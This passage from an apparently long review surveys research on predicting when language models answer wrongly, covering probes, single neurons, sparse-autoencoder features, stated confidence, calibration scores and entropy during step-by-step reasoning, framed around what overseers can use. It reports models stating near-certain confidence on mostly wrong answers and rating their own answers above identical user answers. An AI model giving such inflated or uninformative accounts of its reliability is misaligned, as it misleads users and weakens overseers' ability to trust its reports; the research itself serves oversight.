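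The norm still affected the models' computation. When the researchers pushed hidden states strongly towards a concept, the models became much worse at predicting ordinary text, and letting the norm grow by 20% reversed part of this decline.

These probes were trained to recognise properties of texts, and none predicted whether a model's own answer was right. A linear probe that receives a single number can also only set a threshold, so it would miss a pattern in which errors occur when the hidden state's norm is either very small or very large.

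In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used correctness labels to train random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests used the hidden state at the first word of an answer to predict whether six language models would answer correctly. Rescaling the hidden states left the results virtually identical, so the researchers infer that the classifier is robust to the states' absolute magnitude.

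This is weaker evidence against the norm than it seems. The researchers rescaled each neuron separately, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from other data. This doesn't remove the norm, because a hidden state with unusually extreme values keeps them. Rescaling also makes little difference to a decision tree, which checks whether one number is above a threshold. If a neuron has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, "above 12" becomes "above 1.5". The results with and without rescaling would therefore have been nearly identical whether or not the norm predicts correctness.

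Few studies have directly tested whether the raw norm of the hidden state predicts correctness. A fair test would compare the norms for right and wrong answers in the same model, at the same layer and word position, and check whether they improve on predictions made from output confidence alone. Until someone reports such a test, the evidence against using the norm comes mainly from the concept probes and the rescaling of the hidden state before the output.

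### Neuron 1512

Mann and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, so that it used only 5% to 6% of the layer's 4,096 neurons. The average activation of one of these, neuron 1512, was 27.2 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For the next three neurons on the list, the average was only about 3 higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

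The usefulness of a 27.2 difference as a signal depends on how much the neuron's activation varies. If its activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, the AUROC is about 0.97. With a standard deviation of 100, it is about 0.58. The paper reports neither the spread nor an AUROC for this neuron alone. Neurons also differ in scale, so a difference of 3 in a neuron with small activations could be a stronger signal than a difference of 27.2 in one with very large activations.

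The researchers also fixed the neuron at extreme values, plus or minus 100, while the model answered 200 questions. Accuracy stayed at 54.5%. The neuron was therefore not what made the answers right, or at least not by itself, since disabling it together with four others cost a net four answers. (An unchanged total could also hide equal numbers of answers that flipped each way.)

This could happen through the final rescaling. When one neuron has a huge value, the rescaling shrinks all the others by the same factor. If that neuron has little weight in the scores of the candidate words, the words stay in the same order and the answer doesn't change.

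Clamping tests whether neuron 1512 is necessary, so these results are not evidence against using it as a predictor. It is still unclear whether it predicts errors better than signals that are easier to compute. The paper labels it an "answer-confidence" neuron, and if that label is accurate, it may largely duplicate the output confidence.

Groups of neurons have worked better in text models. *H-Neurons* (2025) searched six language models for neurons whose activity distinguishes hallucinations (fluent but false answers) from faithful answers. A classifier trained only on general trivia, using a small set of these neurons, also worked on biomedical questions and questions about things that do not exist.

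In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) later found that the classifier transferred poorly between domains. Across five models and six domains, including law, finance and flaws in computer code, its AUROC averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 when it was applied to another. The original classifier may have worked on biomedical questions because they ask for facts, as trivia questions do.

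*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict errors, and found that suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons. But the selected neurons only represented larger groups with similar activity, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. Their activity can help predict errors within one domain, but calling them "the hallucination neurons" is misleading.

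### Features found by sparse autoencoders

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activation hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to untangle them. It converts a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z .$$

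The matrices $W$ and constants $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ keeps the activations from being negative. A common training goal is to make

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

as small as possible. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ shows how active feature $i$ is.

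Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used such features to detect hallucinations in Gemma-2-9B. Their method has three stages:

1. For each layer, compute the average feature activations over factual answers. Measure how far hallucinated and factual answers lie from this average, and select the layers in which the difference between the two grows. These were layers 23 to 35 of 42.
2. In these layers, find the 100 features that most favour the wrong word over the correct one, judging by their direction and activation. This step needs the correct answers, but only for the training examples.
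3. Train a classifier on the activations of those 100 features.

The table shows AUROCs on 360 held-out examples from HaluEval, the dataset used for training, and on 4,000 examples from TriviaQA, which was not used for training. HaloScope is an earlier detector that uses whole hidden states.

| Method | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 100 random features from the same layers | 0.76 | 0.68 |

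Feature activations can predict errors, but the large advantage over HaloScope nearly disappeared on new data. The paper also reports two different accuracies on HaluEval, 82.8% and 85.6%, for what appears to be the same system.

The paper's most vivid examples are single features. The answers that activated one feature most strongly all wrongly gave the year 1993, and another feature was associated with confusions such as naming Tesla instead of Edison. But the researchers picked four such features from the top 50 partly because their strongest activations came from hallucinations, so the examples show that such features exist but don't show that a strongly active feature usually signals an error.

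The first stage comes close to testing magnitude because it measures a squared distance. The difference between hallucinated and factual answers grew about 20-fold between layers 23 and 35. But the norm of the hidden state generally grows with depth, so part of this increase may only reflect scale. The paper uses the distance to choose layers and doesn't report an AUROC for using it as a signal.

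In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examined what such features respond to. They tested two small Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets, varying the prompt wording and the order of the options. Classifiers trained on feature activations at the end of the prompt separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. The AUROC was 0.739 for separating confident errors from mostly confident right answers. This suggests that the features carry information about errors that output confidence does not, which would be useful because the models gave over 90% of their wrong answers a probability of at least 0.70.

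The team also adapted HalluSAE to these models, without repeating its search for the best layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for randomly chosen active features. Choosing features for their effect on the answer therefore added very little, unlike in the original result. Differences in models and tasks may explain some of this discrepancy.

Many of the predictive features appeared to track the format of the question. The researchers scored every feature on how much it depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt's wording, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. A feature failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any of the four scores. Of the 711 features that the adapted HalluSAE used, 95.5% failed in every setting that selected them. The criterion is strict, but 95.5% is well above the 59% that would fail if the four scores were unrelated.

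Finally, the team changed one feature at a time, setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it. They made 41,280 such changes to the features that had passed the screening, applying them to the question or the options. These changes made 35 wrong answers right and 36 right answers wrong. Changing features from the adapted HalluSAE at the end of the prompt shifted the gap between the correct option and the best wrong option about seven times as much as changing random features did, but 3,650 attempts corrected only 5 answers and made 9 right answers wrong.

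Dependence on format is a more serious problem for error prediction than these weak effects are. A feature that tracks the letter of the correct option can predict errors as long as the model does worse when that letter is correct, but it may stop working when someone reorders the options or asks an open question.

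## What models say about their own confidence

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, even when a company keeps the model's internals secret, and the answer takes only a few extra words. Reading neurons or features requires access to the model's hidden states, which most users and many overseers don't have.

### Asking for a confidence and scoring the reply

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares three common ways of asking a model how confident it is. In the first, the model gives a percentage from 0 to 100. In the second, it chooses a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers convert to a number between 0 and 1. In the third, the researchers ask the model whether the answer is true and measure the probability it gives to the word "true", a method halfway between stated confidence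 and output confidence. The researchers can ask for confidence along with the question or after the model has answered.

Researchers usually score the replies for calibration. To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), they sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\rvert .$$

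Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the correctness label $y_i$ (1 or 0):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score has the useful property of rewarding honesty. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is

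$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. It follows that a model with overall accuracy $a$ can always get a score of $a(1-a)$ by stating $a$ every time. To do better, it must tend to state higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones.

### A model that always says 95%

If a model answers 100 questions, states 95% confidence each time, and gets 60 right, its confidence is 35 points too high. Someone with correctness labels from earlier questions can fix this by replacing every "95%" with "60%". The last column of the table shows a model that also gets 60 right, but it states 80% on 50 questions and gets 40 of them right, then states 40% on the other 50 and gets 20 right.

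| | Always 95% | Rescaled to 60% | 80% or 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Rescaling fixes the first model's calibration but not its AUROC, because any formula that uses only the stated confidence gives the same result for all answers with the same stated confidence. The second model is equally well calibrated, but an overseer who checks only the answers it gave with 40% confidence will find 30 of the 40 errors.

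A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on average but only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in a task with images, of which 53.4% were right. When asked for its confidence, the model gave 54.7% on average, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right placements from wrong ones, was only 0.648. The model's output probability averaged 97.3%. Rescaling lowered that average to 53.1% but didn't improve the AUROC, which was 0.644 before and 0.623 after, a difference easily explained by chance.

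### Small models on hard questions

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (May 2026) audited open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They varied the wording and format of each question in five ways and asked each model 500 questions for every combination of task and prompt. After each answer, they sent a follow-up message asking the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1.

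The table shows the results for the five main models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.707 |

The five models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was typically 85% to 98%, though most of their answers were wrong. All five were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. Their output probabilities were also too high, but by much less.

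Part of the gap may come from how replies were scored. One of the five prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the default scoring checked only the first character of the reply. On another benchmark, this mismatch sharply lowered measured accuracy, and scoring the same replies properly recovered nearly all of the loss. It is unclear whether the MMLU-Pro averages include that prompt.

On easier tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the output probabilities. This would be expected if models state high confidence regardless of the task, because they are usually right on easy ones. The audit reports no AUROC for stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether the models stated lower confidence when they were wrong.

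With one paraphrase of the question, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies about film reviews, 0.6% about news topics and 4.6% about whether one sentence follows from another. With most other wordings, it did so at least 80% of the time. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this failure, and an overseer whose software skips unreadable replies might never notice it.

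### Training a model to state its confidence

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has a severe ceiling problem. It stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but answered only 57.2% of them correctly, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train the model to do better:

1. Put 2,000 other trivia questions to the model ten times each.
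2. Convert the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that it would not learn to repeat false answers.
4. Train the model to give its most common answer, followed by the target confidence.

Cacioli preregistered the experiment, publishing the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the data. The experiment failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy dropping by 7.6 points, and the preregistered rule was to stop. Step 3 caused the failure by discarding 893 questions, including all 729 that the model never got right. Almost every remaining example had a target near 95%, so the training rewarded high confidence on everything.

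In an exploratory analysis, Cacioli then repeated the training without step 3. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets. The entropy of the original model's first output word had an AUROC of 0.701 without any training.

The retrained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the 494 answers it rated at 5%, and on 77.1% of the 498 it rated at 95%. This is the opposite of the ceiling problem, because the stated confidences are poorly calibrated but separate right from wrong answers, and a reader who knows the true rates can correct them. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on trivia to 49.7%. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions absent from the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

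The paper calls its targets self-consistency, but they measure how many of the ten samples were right, which requires an answer key. Under ordinary self-consistency, ten identical wrong answers would count as full agreement. The paper's AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample self-consistency also depends on the answer key, so an overseer could not obtain that figure on questions whose answers are unknown.

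### More confidence in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed six open models (4 to 70 billion parameters) an MMLU question and one of its four options. The option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models then rated how likely it was to be correct.

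The models were more confident in an answer when it seemed to be their own than when it seemed to be the user's. The average difference was 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 points for percentages and 27 points for verbal phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Flattery would produce the opposite pattern, with higher confidence in the user's answers.

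Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The averages added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers. Presenting them as the user's answers lowered the totals to between 135% and 243%, still far too high.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model about it. This framing requires no training and improves calibration. But three quarters of the options in the main test were wrong by design, so anything that lowers confidence in every option would improve calibration there. The study reports no AUROC, and its plots show no clear separation between right and wrong answers, so the framing may not make errors easier to find.

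It also compared each model with its version before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuned models answered more questions correctly, but their confidence was less well calibrated, with or without the chat format.

### Circuits that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce this excess confidence. The team studied two models with 3 billion parameters, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured the tendency towards high ratings as the model's average score for numbers between 70 and 99 minus its average score for numbers between 0 and 30.

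They then took questions the model had got wrong, replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, and asked the model for its confidence again. In many cases its confidence fell sharply. They compared the activations in the two versions of the conversation and traced the difference in confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 of more than half a million connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the tendency towards high ratings.

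A control experiment suggests why a model loses confidence when it receives the right answer. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement, and the table shows the average change over many questions.

| Replacement | Example | Change in tendency towards high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
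| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The model's confidence fell by about the same amount whether the replacement answer was right, wrong or absurd. The model had been confident in the answer it chose, and replacing that answer with any other removed that confidence.

Stated confidence may still sometimes reflect correctness. The researchers traced the circuit in cases they had selected because inserting the truth sharply lowered confidence. In other cases the truth raised confidence, and the same method found a different set of components, with no overlap among the top ten. These models may therefore have some components that respond to the right answer, though the main circuit can outweigh them.

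Weakening the circuit improved calibration considerably. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ECE on a set of trivia questions fell from 0.570 to as little as 0.018. However, a standard formula that rescales the stated numbers using labelled answers reached 0.008 without changing the model. The paper reports no AUROC, but one result suggests that the intervention can destroy information. Increasing the intervention's strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the Brier score also depends on discrimination, the ratings had probably become more uniform.

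### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Another proposal is that a model represents its chance of being right in one place and its stated confidence in another. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They estimated the difficulty of each question by having the model answer it 50 times. They then trained one linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the hidden state, and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked for nothing else.

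On new questions, one probe accounted for up to 55% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, and the other for up to 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. But the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer, with a cosine below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

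The geometry alone doesn't establish this. Two perpendicular probes can give the same reading if the numbers they use rise and fall together. If the first two entries of every hidden state were equal, as in (3, 3) or (7, 7), a probe that reads only the first entry would always agree with one that reads only the second, even though the two probes are perpendicular. A small cosine could also arise by chance, since two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Behavioural studies that directly compare stated confidence with accuracy provide better evidence that the two differ.

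The paper also reports that the relationship between the accuracy and confidence directions reverses when the model solves the problem and rates its confidence in the same reply. For this comparison, each direction was a difference between average hidden states, such as the high-confidence average minus the low-confidence average. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it did both. These extremes come from layers 21 and 15, so the contrast within any one layer is smaller. But the cosine was negative in every layer for the combined task, which is a reason to ask for confidence separately.

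As a remedy, the researchers read the accuracy probe's estimate and then shifted the model's hidden states until its stated confidence matched. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. An overseer with a working accuracy probe could skip this step and use the probe's estimate directly.

The reply format also affects how much uncertainty a model expresses. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one in which a pencil is in one of three boxes and the text rules out only one. In 300 puzzles without a definite answer, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence with a word like "is" or "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

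The team then found 20 internal features that promoted words of uncertainty. Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 errors in the first format and 30 of 82 in the second, but only 1 of 241 in the third, where the model gave the rating "5" a probability of 0.95 on average. Mazzaccara and colleagues suggest that certainty is the model's default and that uncertainty has to override it. In their tests, the override worked worst for numerical ratings, although these are the easiest format for an overseer to process. They tested only this one small model.

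### Evidence that confidence guides behaviour

However, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide evidence that what a model says about its confidence has some meaning. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, first requiring an answer and then allowing the models to decline. Confidence measured in the first round predicted which questions the models would decline in the second much better than the difficulty or topic of the question did.

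To test whether confidence caused these decisions, the researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's hidden states while it worked on new questions. They subtracted the average hidden state on low-confidence questions from the average on high-confidence ones, then added or removed the resulting direction. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

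Those experiments derived confidence from output probabilities. In a separate step, the models also stated their confidence on a ten-point verbal scale. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model declined, even after accounting for the output probabilities, so it reflects something that matters to the model's choices. However, it was worse than the output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

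But a model can use its confidence to decide which questions to answer and still choose poorly. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's output confidence. If the scores were normally distributed, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence would have raised accuracy to about 94%. Either that AUROC doesn't apply to these questions, or GPT-4o follows its confidence only loosely. Pushing Gemma towards low confidence made it decline far more questions, but its accuracy on the ones it still answered was only 5.5 points higher than when it was pushed towards high confidence.

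### Results from larger and newer models

Most of the failures above come from small models. Larger ones often do better, though not on every task. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions were split equally between spatial puzzles, calculations, finding a particular word in a well-known book, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

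Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and stating 82.7% confidence every time would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence must have been higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367.

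The mix of questions makes good scores easier to get, as the mix of findings did with the chest X-rays. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 92%, 88%, 56% and 28% right in the four categories and had a Brier score of 0.105. Giving the overall average of 66% as the confidence for every question would have scored 0.224, and giving each category's average would have scored 0.157. (The paper gives the volunteer's overall accuracy as 70.5%, which doesn't match the four categories.) More than half of the volunteer's improvement over the overall average could come from noticing that a question about a kiosk is harder than a sum, which is useful but doesn't help to find the wrong sums.

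*Confidence Comes from Experience* (September 2026) evaluated the stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one set of tests, stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.785 and 0.851, higher than self-consistency over ten samples for three of the four models. In two other sets, the AUROCs were between 0.617 and 0.748. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best calibrated throughout, with an ECE of 0.025 in the first set and 0.059 and 0.075 in the others. Its AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.696 and 0.670, a large loss of usefulness that someone monitoring only the small change in calibration would have missed.

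Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested still newer models on reading charts and tables from images.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

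On a quiz with only 34 underlying questions, each in three variants, four of the six models were underconfident. Stated confidence was nearly the same for GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro, but Gemini was wrong five times as often. Gemini had been one of the two best models on *ConfidenceBench*, so its good results on one kind of task did not carry over to another.

These averages don't show whether confidence was lower on the wrong answers. In a harder test, the models had to find evidence in a folder of financial documents. They answered 67.5% to 80.5% of the questions correctly when the folder also contained irrelevant files. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. That test had only 41 questions, all about invented documents, so it needs repeating on a larger scale.

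### How far people rely on confident wording

Even users who never ask a model for a percentage see phrases such as "It's definitely" or "I think" in its replies. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a difficult geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

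On average, people relied on 65% of the replies that opened with strong certainty. To estimate the risk, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to answer MMLU questions using similar phrases and counted how often the strongly worded answers were wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a person relies on a strongly worded answer and is misled.

| Language | People relied on strong wording | GPT-4o was wrong despite strong wording | Product |
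|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the product of the two rates was between 25% and 55%. These estimates are rough because the rates come from different questions. They also assume that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which may not hold when people can read the whole answer or know something about the subject.

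GPT-4o's English answers were wrong 19% of the time overall but 11% of the time when strongly worded, so strong wording was some evidence that an answer was right. It was no such evidence for Llama-3.1-70B, whose English answers were wrong 33% of the time overall and 36% of the time when strongly worded. A user who doesn't know which kind of model wrote "It's definitely" can't tell whether the phrase makes the answer more likely to be right.

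More cautious wording may not solve the problem. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed uncertainty, but the Japanese speakers relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely more on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", than on emphatic ones, so deleting the emphatic phrases could make users less careful.

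## How far uncertainty falls during step-by-step reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An overseer can check how uncertain the model's answer is after each step, instead of asking the model how confident it is at the end. If the model could give many different answers at first and each step narrows them down, the reasoning seems to be working. The drop in uncertainty then looks like a natural measure of how much the reasoning achieved.

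Zhao's *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (March 2026) reported that the size of the drop in uncertainty during reasoning does not predict correctness, but that a steady fall does. Cochran's *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (September 2026) repeated the study on a larger scale. A steady fall again predicted correctness, but the finding about the size of the drop held only in some settings.

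### Sampling answers after each step

Zhao's procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes one chain of reasoning for a question, with little randomness.
2. A program splits the chain into steps, usually at markers such as "Step 2:".
3. After each step, the model continues from that point five times, with more randomness. Each continuation can have at most 150 tokens (words or pieces of words).
4. The program reads the final number in each continuation and computes the entropy of the five answers.

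The entropy at point $k$, $H_k$, is calculated like attention entropy, but with each answer's share of the five continuations replacing each patch's share of the attention. If all five answers differ, the entropy is 1.609. If two continuations give one answer, two give another and the fifth gives a third, it is 1.055. It is 0.500 if four agree, and 0 if all five do.

The total drop is $H_0 - H_N$, the entropy at the first point minus the entropy at the last. The shape depends on what happens in between. A chain is *monotone* if

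$$H_{k+1} \le H_k + 0.01 \quad\text{for every } k,$$

so the entropy may stay level but must not rise by more than a tiny tolerance. The two chains below have the same total drop but different shapes.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total drop | Rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 1.609 | 1.055 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.609 | 0 |
| Chain B | 1.609 | 0.500 | 1.055 | 0 | 1.609 | 1 |

In chain B, four of the five continuations agreed after step 2, but they disagreed more after step 3. Only chain A is monotone, meaning that uncertainty falls at every step. Neither measure uses the right answer, so the five continuations in either chain could have agreed on a wrong number.

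Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, prove that falling entropy does not by itself make the right answer more probable. For each chain of reasoning, they also calculated a correlation that is positive if the right answer becomes more probable as entropy falls. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the average was 0.80 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On algebra problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, it was −0.77, so the right answer tended to become less probable as entropy fell. Training Llama-3.1-8B as an assistant raised its average on GSM8K from −0.32 to 0.76.

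### The first study's results

Zhao first ran a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 300 GSM8K problems. Of the 221 monotone chains, 68.8% ended in a right answer, compared with 46.8% of the other 79, a gap of 21.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 34.3). The rank correlation between the total drop in uncertainty and correctness was −0.059, not significantly different from zero. The average drop was slightly larger for wrong answers (0.68) than for right ones (0.59), which Zhao attributes to chains that settle quickly on a wrong answer.

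The gap makes the shape look like a better signal than it is. The yes/no flag had an AUROC of only 0.591, because 69 of the 111 wrong answers also came from monotone chains.

Keeping only the monotone chains raised accuracy from 63.0% to 68.8%. Keeping the same number of answers by preferring short chains, which takes no extra computation, gave 65.6%. Keeping the answers that the model itself rated highest gave 62.4%, no better than keeping them all. Another baseline wrote three full chains per question, took the majority answer and kept the questions with the most agreement. It reached 70.6% with about 830 tokens per question, compared with roughly 1,500 for the step-by-step method, though three points of the improvement came from the vote itself. Monotonicity still had some predictive value after Zhao accounted for agreement among the three chains and for the lengths of the chain and the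 question.

The shape result also held on complete benchmarks. The gap was 11.5 points on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 33.3 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On MATH-500, accuracy also fell with the number of rises in uncertainty, from 63.7% for chains with no rise to 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more.

Zhao measured the total drop only in the pilot, so the finding that it fails as a signal comes from a single, unusual run. Qwen answered 63.0% of the pilot problems correctly but about 89.5% of the full GSM8K set, from which the pilot problems were randomly sampled. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference, and the paper doesn't say what else differed between the two runs. Three more runs of 300 problems each, also with higher accuracy than the pilot, gave gaps of 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points, so the pilot's 21.9-point gap is probably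 too high as a general estimate.

### A preregistered reproduction

Cochran preregistered the hypotheses and success criteria, then ran four open models on every problem in both benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B was again the main model. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are ordinary assistant models of similar size, while R1-Distill-7B imitates DeepSeek-R1 and tends to write much longer reasoning. To meet the criterion for the shape of the fall in uncertainty, the main model's accuracy gap had to have a confidence interval above zero on both benchmarks. To meet the criterion for the total drop, the drop's rank correlation with correctness had to lie between −0.10 and 0.10.

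| Model and benchmark | Accuracy gap by shape (points) | Correlation of total drop with correctness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 9.6 | −0.018 (−0.074 to 0.038) |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 27.5 | 0.414 (0.342 to 0.489) |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 20.7 | 0.030 (−0.031 to 0.089) |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 7.5 | 0.163 (0.086 to 0.236) |
| Llama, GSM8K | 21.9 | 0.126 (0.071 to 0.184) |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 21.9 | 0.370 (0.297 to 0.442) |
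| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 48.9 | 0.459 (0.409 to 0.506) |
| R1-Distill, MATH-500 | 10.0 | 0.379 (0.297 to 0.456) |

The shape result held for the main model and both other assistant models. The main model's gaps were close to Zhao's 11.5 and 33.3 points. The gaps for R1-Distill mean little, because only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K chains and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 chains were monotone, with no rises in uncertainty. The number of rises still predicted correctness for R1-Distill, as in all eight settings.

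The total drop met its criterion in two settings and missed it in six. Two of the six misses are unclear, because the intervals for Llama on GSM8K and Mistral on MATH-500 extend below 0.10. In the other four, the interval starts near 0.3 or higher. Only Qwen on GSM8K matches the conditions of the original measurement, and there the results agree. Cochran therefore didn't contradict any number Zhao had published, but did show that the total drop can predict correctness, even for the same model.

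A proposed shortcut, measuring only the first two changes in entropy, did worse in the reproduction than in the pilot. In the pilot, those changes produced 76% of the gap for 60% of the computation, which suggested that an overseer could stop measuring early. For Qwen, Cochran found that they produced 50% of the gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. The share was highest for Mistral on GSM8K, at 85%, but half of those chains had three or fewer measured points, so the first two changes often covered the whole chain.

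### The entropy at the end

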